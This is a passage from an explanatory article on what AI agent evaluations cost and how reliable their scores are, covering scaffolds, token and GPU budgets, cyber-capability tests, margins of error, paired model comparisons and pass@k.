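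The team also compared higher and lower reasoning effort in 36 pairs of runs, each pair using the same model, scaffold and benchmark. The higher setting improved accuracy in 15 pairs and gave equal or lower accuracy in the other 21. The paper's abstract overstates this result as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", since the 21 pairs include ties.

I would not read much into a split of 21 to 15, because most of the passes were single attempts and one task is worth two percentage points on a 50-task benchmark. For Anthropic's models, high effort also meant a limit of only 4,096 reasoning tokens. A higher limit might have helped more, or less. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* does offer some support from a different experiment, in which accuracy often levelled off or fell when agents had to work for longer.

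Higher reasoning effort did not always cost more, either. On GAIA, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $415 without extra reasoning and $114 with it, using the same scaffold, and its scores were almost the same (37.0% and 35.8%). This may be because the model needed fewer steps when it reasoned longer at each one. Repeated input grows with the square of the number of steps, so a modest reduction in steps can offset the cost of much more reasoning.

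Newer models have since scored higher on some of these benchmarks for less money. Princeton University's *HAL*, the live version of the leaderboard, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 77.8% on CORE-Bench Hard for $87, compared with 51.1% for $412 with Opus 4.1. After correcting grading errors by hand, the team raised Opus 4.5's score to 95.5% and declared the benchmark solved. Part of the improvement came from a newer scaffold, since Opus 4.5 did much worse with the older one. On GAIA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 74.5% for $178, while the best Opus 4.1 result was 68.5% for $562. The leaderboard had 26,597 runs when the team paused adding new models to work on measuring reliability.

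### The effect of the scaffold

GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 were run with different scaffolds on Online Mind2Web, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the model or the scaffold caused the difference in cost. Other comparisons on the leaderboard are cleaner because only the scaffold differs.

| Model on Online Mind2Web | SeeAct | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $171, 42.3% | $736, 32.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $246, 36.7% | $1,577, 40.0% |
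| GPT-4.1 | $271, 30.3% | $237, 36.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $5, 26.7% | $9, 29.0% |

The best-value scaffold varies by model, so a tester can't choose one for all of them. Switching from SeeAct to Browser-Use made the test more than four times as expensive for GPT-5, which wrote 46.6 million tokens instead of 12.2 million, and lowered its score by ten points. For Sonnet 4, the same switch made the test more than six times as expensive and raised the score by about three points. GPT-4.1 was slightly cheaper with Browser-Use and scored higher.

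The general-purpose scaffold cost less than the specialised one in 20 of 24 comparisons, but usually scored lower. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, the specialised scaffold scored higher with 11 of the 12 model settings. Testers who choose the cheaper scaffold may therefore understate what a model can do.

Exgentic's *Open Agent Leaderboard* treats the model, its tools, its planning strategy and its way of recovering from errors as a single system, and reports both quality and cost. Hugging Face attributes the 33-fold cost spread in Exgentic's $22,000 comparison to the scaffold, but some of the spread may come from the models, which can also differ in price. On Online Mind2Web, changing only the scaffold changed the cost by a factor of roughly four to six for two of the models, which is a safer guide to the scaffold's effect.

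Two other studies that Hugging Face cites found cheap alternatives to expensive agents. In CLEAR, a 2025 study of six agents on 300 business tasks, the most accurate configurations cost 4.4 to 10.8 times as much as efficient ones with comparable performance. *AI Agents That Matter*, from 2024, found that simple agents could beat elaborate ones on a set of short programming problems at a fiftieth of the cost.

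### Costs with models from 2026

More recent figures come from the OpenHands Index, a public leaderboard that tests models on software and research tasks using a single scaffold, OpenHands. Shi and colleagues retrieved these figures in June 2026. Each is the cost of one pass, with the average per task in brackets.

| Benchmark (number of tasks) | Claude 5 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
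| SWE-bench Multimodal (517) | $2,270 ($4.39) | $1,453 ($2.81) | $641 ($1.24) |
| SWE-bench Verified (500) | $715 ($1.43) | $760 ($1.52) | $935 ($1.87) |
| SWT-bench (500) | $735 ($1.47) | $460 ($0.92) | $810 ($1.62) |
| GAIA (165) | $1,305 ($7.91) | $122 ($0.74) | $297 ($1.80) |
| Commit0 (54) | $674 ($12.48) | $300 ($5.56) | $64 ($1.19) |
| **All five (1,736)** | **$5,699 ($3.28)** | **$3,095 ($1.78)** | **$2,747 ($1.58)** |

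Which model is cheapest depends on the benchmark. Claude 5 cost the least on SWE-bench Verified but more than ten times as much as GPT-5.5 on GAIA, so the SWE-bench results would have been a poor basis for a GAIA budget.

The number of tasks in a benchmark is also a poor predictor of its total cost. Running Claude 5 on the 54 tasks of Commit0 cost almost as much as running it on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, or $12.48 per task compared with $1.43. Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, cost less per task on Commit0 ($1.19) than on SWE-bench Verified ($1.87).

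The SWE-bench costs of $1.43 to $1.87 per task for the three newer models are much lower than the leaderboard's highest figures from 2025, when Claude Opus 4.1 cost $1,790 for 50 tasks, or about $36 per task. The real drop is probably much smaller, because the older figure doesn't include the discount for cached input, which alone cut input costs by a factor of eight in the 100-step example. The models, scaffolds and selection of tasks also differ.

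### Tasks that involve training models

When an agent has to train a model or run a lengthy experiment, the tester pays for processor time as well as tokens. This part of the bill follows a simpler rule:

> machine cost = tasks × attempts × hours allowed × processors × price per GPU-hour

Machine costs are proportional to the time allowed and don't depend on the price of the model being tested. The table below shows recalculated costs for one full evaluation on five benchmarks, at the hourly rates Hugging Face assumed in April 2026, which were $1.50 for an Nvidia A10 and $2.50 for the faster H100.

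| Benchmark | Work in one evaluation | GPU-hours | Machines | Tokens and grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench (2024) | 75 competitions, 24 hours each on one A10 | 1,800 | $2,700 | about $2,800 |
| RE-Bench (2024) | 7 environments, up to 8 hours each on 1 to 6 H100s | 56 to 336 | $140 to $840 | not included |
| PaperBench (2025) | 20 papers, 12 hours each on one A10 | 240 | $360 | $9,320 |
| ResearchGym (2026) | 5 tasks, 3 attempts each, up to 24 hours on one GPU | 360 | $540 | up to $150 |
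| InferenceBench (2026) | 4 scenarios, 3 attempts each, 2 hours on one H100 | 24 | $60 | not included |

**MLE-bench** has the highest machine costs of the five because it gives an agent a full day for each competition. With OpenAI's o1-preview, the tokens cost about as much as the machines, at $1,913 for input and $900 for output, which brings the total to $5,513.

Processors account for only $360 of the cost of **PaperBench**. Most of the cost is the $8,000 for o1's attempts, and grading with o3-mini adds $1,320. These add up to $9,680, slightly more than the "about $9,500" that Hugging Face gives. With o1 as the grader, the total would be about $25,000.

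Those prices are for o1, a model from 2024. GPT-6 Astra costs two-thirds as much for new input and five-sixths as much for output, so the same attempts would cost roughly $5,300 to $6,700 before any change in caching, though a current model might use far more or fewer tokens. OpenAI also made PaperBench Code-Dev, a version that checks the agent's code without running it, so it no longer tests whether the agent can reproduce the results. This version halves the cost of the attempts to about $4,000 and reduces grading to $10 per paper, for a total of $4,200.

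RE-Bench, METR's test of research engineering, has fairly modest machine costs. The lower figure in the table is based on one H100 for every environment and the upper figure on six, so the actual machine cost of a pass is between them. Neither figure includes tokens. METR gives human experts the same time and equipment as the agents, and their attempts are a separate expense.

The newer benchmarks don't necessarily cost more, because their makers often set tight limits. In ResearchGym, agents develop and test new methods for problems from published papers, but each task is limited to $10 of tokens and a single small processor. At the A10 rate, a full evaluation with three attempts at each task would cost at most $690. Hugging Face gives a range of $540 to $1,260, which its stated rates don't fully explain.

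*InferenceBench* (2026) tests how fast an agent can make a language model run on one H100 GPU. The software running the agent keeps prompting it to continue for two hours, so every attempt takes the full time. The researchers tested 15 agent configurations in 180 attempts, which used 360 GPU-hours. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, that comes to $900, not counting tokens or the separate tests of conventional methods.

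The best agent made the model about 8 times as fast as the basic setup, but a conventional method, an automated search through the settings of existing software, made it 11.5 times as fast in the same two hours. Of the 180 attempts by agents, 63 failed to produce a valid result. A failed attempt uses as much processor time as a successful one, so a tester has to budget for every hour allowed.

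## How much compute does a model need before a low score counts?

A token budget limits the cost of an agentic test, but it can also lower the score. When a model uses up the budget, the scaffold stops the run and the tester usually records a failure. The score alone doesn't show whether the model was unable to do the task or needed more tokens.

The token budget matters most when a tester wants to rule out a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a computer network. If an attack takes a model 30 million tokens and the budget is 2.5 million, the model will fail however often the tester repeats the run. Someone who gives the same model more tokens could still succeed.

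The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has a test called The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it on a budget below 30 million tokens.

### Scores at larger budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures how scores change as the token budget grows. The AISI-led team ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks and added earlier AISI results on two cybersecurity benchmarks. This brought the total to 12 models, though no benchmark covers all 12. Budgets ranged from 5 million tokens per run to 100 million for The Last Ones.

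The scaffold summarised earlier work once the record passed 130,000 tokens, so a run could continue beyond the amount of text the model can read at once. On the five main benchmarks, the model could submit up to 999 answers, and a second language model ended the run if three answers in a row were effectively the same. Each model had ten runs per task on these benchmarks. In five runs the scaffold gave the model each answer's score, and in the other five it only confirmed that the answer was saved. Either way, the run counted as a success if any answer was correct.

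| Benchmark | What it tests | Usual budget per run (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Command-line work | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
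| HealthBench (Hard) | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Where the usual budget is a range, the gain is measured from the top of it. Scores at the usual budgets understated ability considerably on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, but hardly at all on the other three. The two large gains varied widely between models. The team used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so each problem changes the score by about eight points.

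Some of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam may come from trying one answer after another. The gain was 15.5 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 8.3 points when it wasn't, and scores kept climbing for 12 or 13 answers. Few people asking an expert question could give a model that feedback. Such feedback is closer to normal in programming or hacking, where code either works or fails.

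The small gain on Terminal-Bench depends on the starting point, since it is measured from 7.3 million tokens, the most that published tests typically allow. AISI starts from 1 million instead and reports that raising the token limit to 10 million improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

The team also checked whether each curve was still rising at the end:

> growth at the limit = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) / log₁₀ 2

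This is the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and the team treated anything below 1 as nearly flat. All six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench, as were all ten on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a system to find a hidden string. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score and Anthropic's Mythos Preview at a high one. On FrontierMath, the older models flattened early, but the newer ones generally kept improving. Results were mixed on SWE-Bench Pro and Humanity's Last Exam. On HealthBench, every model flattened within the usual 16,000 tokens.

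A score counts as "still rising" if doubling the budget adds just 0.3 percentage points, which is a very low threshold. On the 355 capture-the-flag runs, it means two more successes. All ten models met the threshold, which is more telling.

A score that stops rising with longer runs doesn't prove that the model has reached its limit, either. Longer runs did not raise HealthBench scores, but splitting the same 10 million tokens across ten separate runs and counting only the best one raised the average success rate from 50% to 78%. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same change raised it from 42% to 61%. On the three benchmarks where models used tools, the gain was only three to six points. These gains depend on being able to pick out the best of the ten answers, which is often hard in medicine.

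A budget large enough for last year's models may be too small for this year's. McFadyen and colleagues compared model generations on six benchmarks. Newer models solved more tasks on all six and were more consistent on five, but they needed fewer tokens on only four. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* also reports that the largest useful budget grows over time. It finds no consistent trend in how much a model gains per token, whereas AISI reports that newer models gain more from extra compute.

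### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI compared the tokens that models need for a task with the time a skilled person needs. It used 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, and for each task it took the fewest tokens with which any model had succeeded. The relationship is roughly a power law:

> tokens needed ≈ *c* × (human time)^*a*, with *a* between about 0.7 and 1.0

Here *c* is a constant. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens, so a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. Individual tasks vary a lot around this trend. AISI also gives a rule of thumb of thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour and billions for a week, which rises faster than the fitted curve. If a one-minute task took 5,000 tokens, a 40-hour task would need only 12 million with an exponent of 1.

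The token budget also changes a model's time horizon, which here means how long a task can take a human before the model's success rate falls below 80%. For the best recent models on AISI's cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when they had more than 10 million tokens.

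Progress looks faster at the larger budget as well. AISI previously estimated from tests with 2.5 million tokens that the horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Applying that increase to the earlier estimate would give a doubling every 2.9 months, although the two estimates cover different periods.

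### What a larger budget costs

AISI's capture-the-flag suite has 71 tasks. With five runs per task and a limit of 50 million tokens per run, a model can use up to 71 × 5 × 50 million = 17.75 billion tokens. At an assumed average price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost $17,750, compared with about $890 if the limit were 2.5 million.

Testers rarely pay the maximum, because a run can end as soon as the model succeeds. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes earlier experiments with Irregular, a company that also tests AI models for cyber risks. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and less than $60 for the most expensive run. At $10 each, 355 runs would cost $3,550, a fifth of the maximum.

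The assumed price of $1 per million tokens is probably too low for today's most expensive models. The earlier 100-step example on GPT-6 Astra costs about $1.47 per million tokens, even with caching. At that price, the suite would cost at most about $26,000.

The five main benchmarks in the McFadyen study allowed much more, up to 54.8 billion tokens per model. The models probably used only a small part of this. SWE-Bench Pro accounts for more than half of the allowance, and fewer than 8% of its runs reached the limit. Most unsuccessful runs ended because the model kept giving the same answer.

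AISI found that the success rate rose by about the same amount every time the token budget doubled, so each further gain takes more tokens than the last. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, which could take it past a danger threshold. That is about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would require 100 million tokens per run, and the 5.4 after that, 200 million.

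Irregular suggests using the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when the model spends more tokens on dead ends. The budget at the lowest point is a reasonable limit for estimating what an attacker would pay per success. It is less suitable for ruling out an ability, because the hardest tasks may need a larger budget than the average task. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it sets by checking whether more compute still lets a model solve new tasks.

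On a fixed budget, longer runs mean fewer tasks. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) reports that one pass through LoopsBench, a benchmark of long coding tasks, can cost $11,354. The researchers wanted to compare many settings, so they ran only a quarter of the tasks.

One long run may also be a poor way to use a large budget. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems, such as making a piece of code run faster. The agents kept improving, but at the largest budgets they gained less by continuing than they would have by starting again. On a packing puzzle, splitting 100 million tokens between three runs scored 264 Elo points higher than using them all in one. A 264-point lead in Elo, a rating system from chess, means winning about 82% of comparisons. Three runs also beat ten short ones, by 355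 points. To find the best a model can do, a tester may therefore have to try several ways of dividing the budget, which adds to the cost.

### Unsolved mathematics at $300 per problem

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a test of 68 conjectures chosen by the mathematician Thomas Bloom. Paul Erdős posed or studied all of them, and they were still unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the proof. It gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

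GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different agent setups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
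| 74 | Whether an almost two-colourable graph can need infinitely many colours | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | How many primes divide the product of all pairwise sums in a set | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Whether a graph with enough edges contains every tree of a given size | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How many edges a graph can have while avoiding a given pattern | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

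The 14 successful attempts together cost about $4,600, or 2% of the total spending. The rest went on attempts that produced no valid proof, including 172 on 56 problems that Astra never solved.

Every success on three of the five problems (1, 548 and 571) cost more than $300, so a $300 limit would have prevented all of those successes. But a higher limit alone would not have been enough to solve them reliably. The number of attempts mattered too, since Astra solved problems 548 and 571 in only one of three attempts each.

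*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) puts the expected cost of a solution at about $10,000 ($300 divided by the 3% success rate). Across all attempts, the cost was about $44,000 per problem solved.

The benchmark run on Astra also seems to have cost more than the roughly $20,000 that Epoch reports. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's price, so the scaffold calculated spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's lower price. As a result, attempts that should have stopped at $300 cost $545 to $572. Sixty-five failed attempts at that cost, plus three that produced a proof, bring the total to between $36,000 and $38,000. Epoch corrected the score by leaving out problem 1, which Astra had solved for $405, over the $300 limit.

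A model can also fail this test because it found an argument but couldn't write it in Lean. When researchers translated an earlier 18-page AI proof into Lean, the result was 1.2 million lines long.

By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. The scores of zero at $300 therefore poorly predicted how long the problems would remain unsolved.

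### Coding runs of up to a billion tokens

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark built with METR, tests whether a model can recreate an existing program without seeing its source code. The new program must match the original's output exactly on every test. Many coding benchmarks limit spending to around $1 to $10 per task, even for work that would take a person weeks. The original MirrorCode experiments allowed 1 billion tokens per run on all but the largest programs.

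Claude Opus 4.7 recreated gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Its best version passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which strictly counts as a failure. Epoch estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks for the same task. A $10 limit would have stopped the run at 4% of its final cost. The model may have seen the original code in training, although Epoch found no sign that memorisation explains most of the results.

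Models failed the hardest tasks even with large budgets. One run on one of the largest programs lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that no model fully recreated any program in the largest category. Failure after spending $2,600 is far stronger evidence of a limit in a model's ability than failure after spending $10.

Epoch AI now allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per run on the public leaderboard, where each model attempts 30 tasks three times. The time limit would still have stopped the 19-day run less than halfway through. That run cost about $137 a day. If all 90 of a model's runs lasted seven days at that rate, testing the model would cost about $86,000.

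### Would anyone spend this much?

Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, argued that test results are useful even when each attempt at a task costs thousands of dollars, which few people would pay. The price of a given level of performance falls quickly, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year in his estimates, so these results give early warning of what will soon be cheap. He thought thorough testing might cost millions of dollars a year, but that without it, people would have little time to prepare for abilities about to become widely available.

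At Cottier's rates, a task that costs $2,600 today would cost between $3 and $290 a year from now. At the slower and much less certain rate that Gundlach and colleagues estimated for software tasks, it would cost about $550. The Decoder reports that in early MirrorCode results, Claude Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Opus 4.1 on the same tasks, while GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5. An expensive result is therefore a warning, but these figures vary too much to reliably predict when the same result will become cheap.

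Many cyberattacks already cost little. AISI's runs averaged $10, which almost anyone could afford. The tester's bill is large because it covers hundreds of runs, whereas an attacker may need only one success. But attackers also pay for failed attempts, which can add a lot to the total. In the Erdős results, most of the successful proofs cost a few hundred dollars, but finding solutions to five problems cost $220,000, including failed attempts.

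The objection is stronger when each success costs thousands of dollars. A score at that budget shows what a government or a rich company could do now, and perhaps what others could do later, but not what an ordinary user can do today. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets. This needn't cost more than testing at the highest budget alone. If the tester records how many tokens the model had used at each success, a run of 50 million tokens also shows what the model had achieved after 2.5 million.

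## How many tasks and repeated runs does a reliable score take?

A benchmark contains only a sample of the tasks its makers could have written, and a model may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Any score is therefore an estimate. More tasks or more runs make it more precise, and telling two similar models apart can take thousands of tasks or runs.

### The margin of error on one score

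Suppose a model attempts each of *n* unrelated tasks once and passes a share *p* of them. The standard error is the typical distance between this score and the one the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar tasks:

> standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If a model passes 50 of 100 tasks, the standard error is 5 points and the interval runs from about 40% to 60%. The table shows the margin and cost for other numbers of tasks. The costs assume $3.26 per task, which is Artificial Analysis's average for GPT-6 Astra on its index.

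| Tasks, one run each | Margin at a score of 50% | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±13.9 points | $163 |
| 100 | ±9.8 | $326 |
| 500 | ±4.4 | $1,630 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | $3,260 |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 | $32,600 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many tasks. The margin is widest at a score of 50% and narrows towards either end of the scale. For example, a score of 90% on 100 tasks has a margin of ±5.9 points.

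The formula rests on the central limit theorem (CLT) and is unreliable for small benchmarks. If a model passes all 30 tasks in a benchmark, the standard error is zero, as though the result were certain. The position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* argues that CLT-based methods usually understate uncertainty greatly when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred questions. Many of the expensive agentic benchmarks are that small. CORE-Bench Hard, for instance, has 45 tasks.

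### Repeating runs or adding tasks

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats an evaluation as an experiment and splits the variance of a score, which is the square of its standard error, by source. If the model attempts each task *K* times:

> variance of the score = (σ²_between + σ²_within / *K*) / *n*

The between-task variance, σ²_between, measures how much the model's true success rate differs from task to task. The within-task variance, σ²_within, measures how much its results vary by chance when it repeats the same task. More runs give a better estimate of the success rate on each task, which reduces the error that within-task variance adds to the score. They don't reduce the error from between-task variance, because the benchmark may still happen to contain unusually easy tasks. Adding tasks reduces both sources of error.

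In Miller's example, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so the between-task variance is 1/12 and the within-task variance is 1/6. A benchmark of 100 tasks then has the following margins.

| Runs per task | Total runs | Margin | Margin if every run used a new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | ±9.8 points | ±9.8 points |
| 2 | 200 | ±8.0 | ±6.9 |
| 4 | 400 | ±6.9 | ±4.9 |
| 8 | 800 | ±6.3 | ±3.5 |

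Even an unlimited number of runs on the same tasks would leave a margin of error of ±5.7 points. If suitable tasks already exist, a tester who can afford 800 runs can estimate the average score more precisely by running 800 tasks once each than by running 100 tasks eight times each.

Variance between tasks doesn't matter if the tester cares only about the tasks in the test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of important open problems, such as whether P equals NP in computer science. Nobody would treat that question as a sample from a larger set of similar ones.

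For some multiple-choice tests, the tester can remove the within-task variance without repeated runs. If the model answers in a single token, the tester can score the probability it gives to the correct option instead of sampling an answer. This doesn't work when the model reasons before answering or acts over many steps, as it does in most of the expensive tests.

### Related questions count for less

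The standard error formula assumes that the questions are unrelated, but reading tests often ask several questions about the same passage. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller therefore recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for questions that belong together:

> clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)

Here *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the scores on two different questions from the same cluster, *s̄* is the average score, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. The term is large when a model tends to pass or fail whole clusters.

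In results from Anthropic's models, this correction tripled the standard error on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The score was only as precise as one from about 1,000 unrelated questions. The standard error nearly doubled on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. It grew by only about 10% on RACE-H, which, like DROP, is a reading test.

Repeated runs of one task also form a cluster, so five runs on each of 100 tasks are not 500 independent results. Treating them as independent would give a standard error of 2.2 points at a score of 50%. If the tasks' success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the correct figure is 3.4 points.

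### The price of comparing two models

A tester often wants to know whether a new model is better than another one. The number of tasks this takes depends on the smallest difference worth detecting, δ:

> *n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the difference on one task / δ²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size δ.

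When a model passes about half its tasks, the pass-or-fail result of one run has a variance of about 0.25. If the two models take separate sets of tasks, the difference between their results has a variance of about 0.5. Detecting a 3-point gap then takes 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.03², or about 4,360 tasks per model, which cost about $14,200 at $3.26 a task.

Miller recommends a paired comparison, in which both models take the same tasks and the tester analyses the difference on each one. If the models' results have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference falls to 0.25, so the tester needs about 2,180 tasks and pays $7,100 per model. But pairing requires the results for each task, so if a developer has published only an average, an outsider has to run its model again.

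A correlation of 0.5 between two models' results is realistic. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks the variance of the difference between two models' results was about the same as the variance of one model's results, as a correlation of 0.5 implies. At that correlation, a paired comparison on a benchmark of 500 tasks with one run each can reliably detect gaps of about 6 points or more.

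Miller's own example gives a much lower requirement, 969 questions for a 3-point gap, and he suggests that new evaluations have at least 1,000. The example assumes no within-task variance, so it doesn't apply to a single run of an agent. It also miscalculates the variance of the difference as 1/9. The paper's inputs give 1/12, which lowers the requirement to about 727.

If the within-task variance is set back to 1/6 for both models and their underlying success rates are still correlated at 0.5, the same example shows how repeated runs can replace new tasks.

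| Runs per task | Tasks needed | Runs per model | Cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,634 | 3,634 | $11,800 |
| 4 | 1,454 | 5,816 | $19,000 |
| 10 | 1,018 | 10,180 | $33,200 |

Running each task ten times saves the benchmark's makers from writing about 2,600 more tasks, but it adds nearly $43,000 to the cost of running the two models, or about $16 for each task saved. An hour of an expert's time to write a task usually costs more than that, so repeated runs are likely to be cheaper for a single comparison. If enough models are tested, writing the extra tasks becomes cheaper.

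Repeated runs can help more when comparing two models than when scoring one. Similar models tend to do poorly on the same tasks, so pairing their results task by task cancels much of the between-task variance. What remains is mostly random variation between runs, which repetition reduces. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 problems, Wang estimates that without pairing or repetition, two models scoring near 50% must differ by 11 points to be statistically distinguishable. Either method alone lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

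The gain can be even larger when comparing two versions of the same model. Wang used SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task test of software repair, to compare versions trained from the same starting point. Averaging 36 runs per task instead of using one would make it possible to detect differences about a quarter as large, but the test would cost 36 times as much.

### How much do identical runs differ?

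In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much chance affects scores on SWE-bench Verified, an agentic benchmark. They tested three open models, each with two scaffolds and two temperature settings. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. Ten full passes through the benchmark in each of the 12 configurations produced 60,000 task runs and used 25.6 billion tokens.

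The best and worst of ten identical passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. The median standard deviation, the typical distance of one pass from the average, was 1.5 points. With that much variation, the team calculates that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine passes per agent and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

Recent models cost $715 to $935 per pass on the OpenHands Index, so nine passes would cost about $6,400 to $8,400 per model, and 36 would cost about $26,000 to $34,000. These are rough estimates, because chance variation may differ for models stronger than those in the experiment, the best of which solved about 64% of the tasks.

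Those 36 passes would show which agent does better on these 500 tasks, but not necessarily on others like them. With Miller's evenly spread success rates and a correlation of 0.5, the smallest difference in general ability you could reliably detect with 500 tasks is about 3.6 points, even with unlimited passes. That minimum would be lower for two very similar models.

Results varied between runs even at temperature zero, where the model should always choose the most likely token, because the software that serves a model still introduces small numerical differences. In one case, two runs produced the same first 93 tokens, but then one looked for some code in a single file and failed the task, while the other searched a whole directory and succeeded.

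Lowering the temperature can also change what the test measures. The model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero with the same scaffold. Miller had advised against changing the temperature to reduce variance, both for this reason and because doing so can turn chance within tasks into larger differences between tasks, which repeated runs cannot reduce.

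A stable average can hide a lot of variation on individual tasks. *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, repeated one configuration of the model GLM-5.1 five times. The overall quality score had a standard deviation of less than one point on a 100-point scale. Of the 32 test cases, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and passed the other 16 in some runs but not others. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) ran each pairing 52 times on a single coding task. This measures chance variation on that task much better, but gives no information about differences between tasks.

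Few published benchmarks have reported this uncertainty. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Practice may have improved since then, but in 2026 Bjarnason and colleagues still described a single run per task as standard for agents, and cost is one reason for that.

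*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models on 47 simulated cases in which an agent helps a patient obtain medical care, with three runs per case. The median confidence interval was 22 points wide. The best model was not significantly better than the next five, although the six scores ranged from 44.0% to 52.5%.

Running the 47 cases three times cost between $28 and $770 per model. Narrowing a 22-point interval to 6 points would take about 630 cases. With three runs of each, testing Claude Opus 5 would cost about $10,300, and expert advocates would have to review hundreds more cases.

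### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Repeated runs also show whether a model is consistent. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^*k* is the chance that all of them do. A hacker who can keep trying needs only one success, so pass@*k* better reflects the risk of an attack. Pass^*k* is more relevant to an airline whose AI agent changes customers' bookings, because the agent needs to succeed every time.

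If a model makes *m* runs at a task and *c* of them succeed, the estimates for that task are:

> pass@*k* = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)
>
> pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If a model succeeds in three of five runs on a task, there are C(5, 2) = 10 ways to choose two runs. Nine of these pairs include at least one success, so pass@2 is 90%. Three pairs consist only of successes, so pass^2 is 30%. The benchmark's result is the average over all tasks. Each task needs at least *k* runs, so measuring pass^8 costs at least eight times as much as running each task once.

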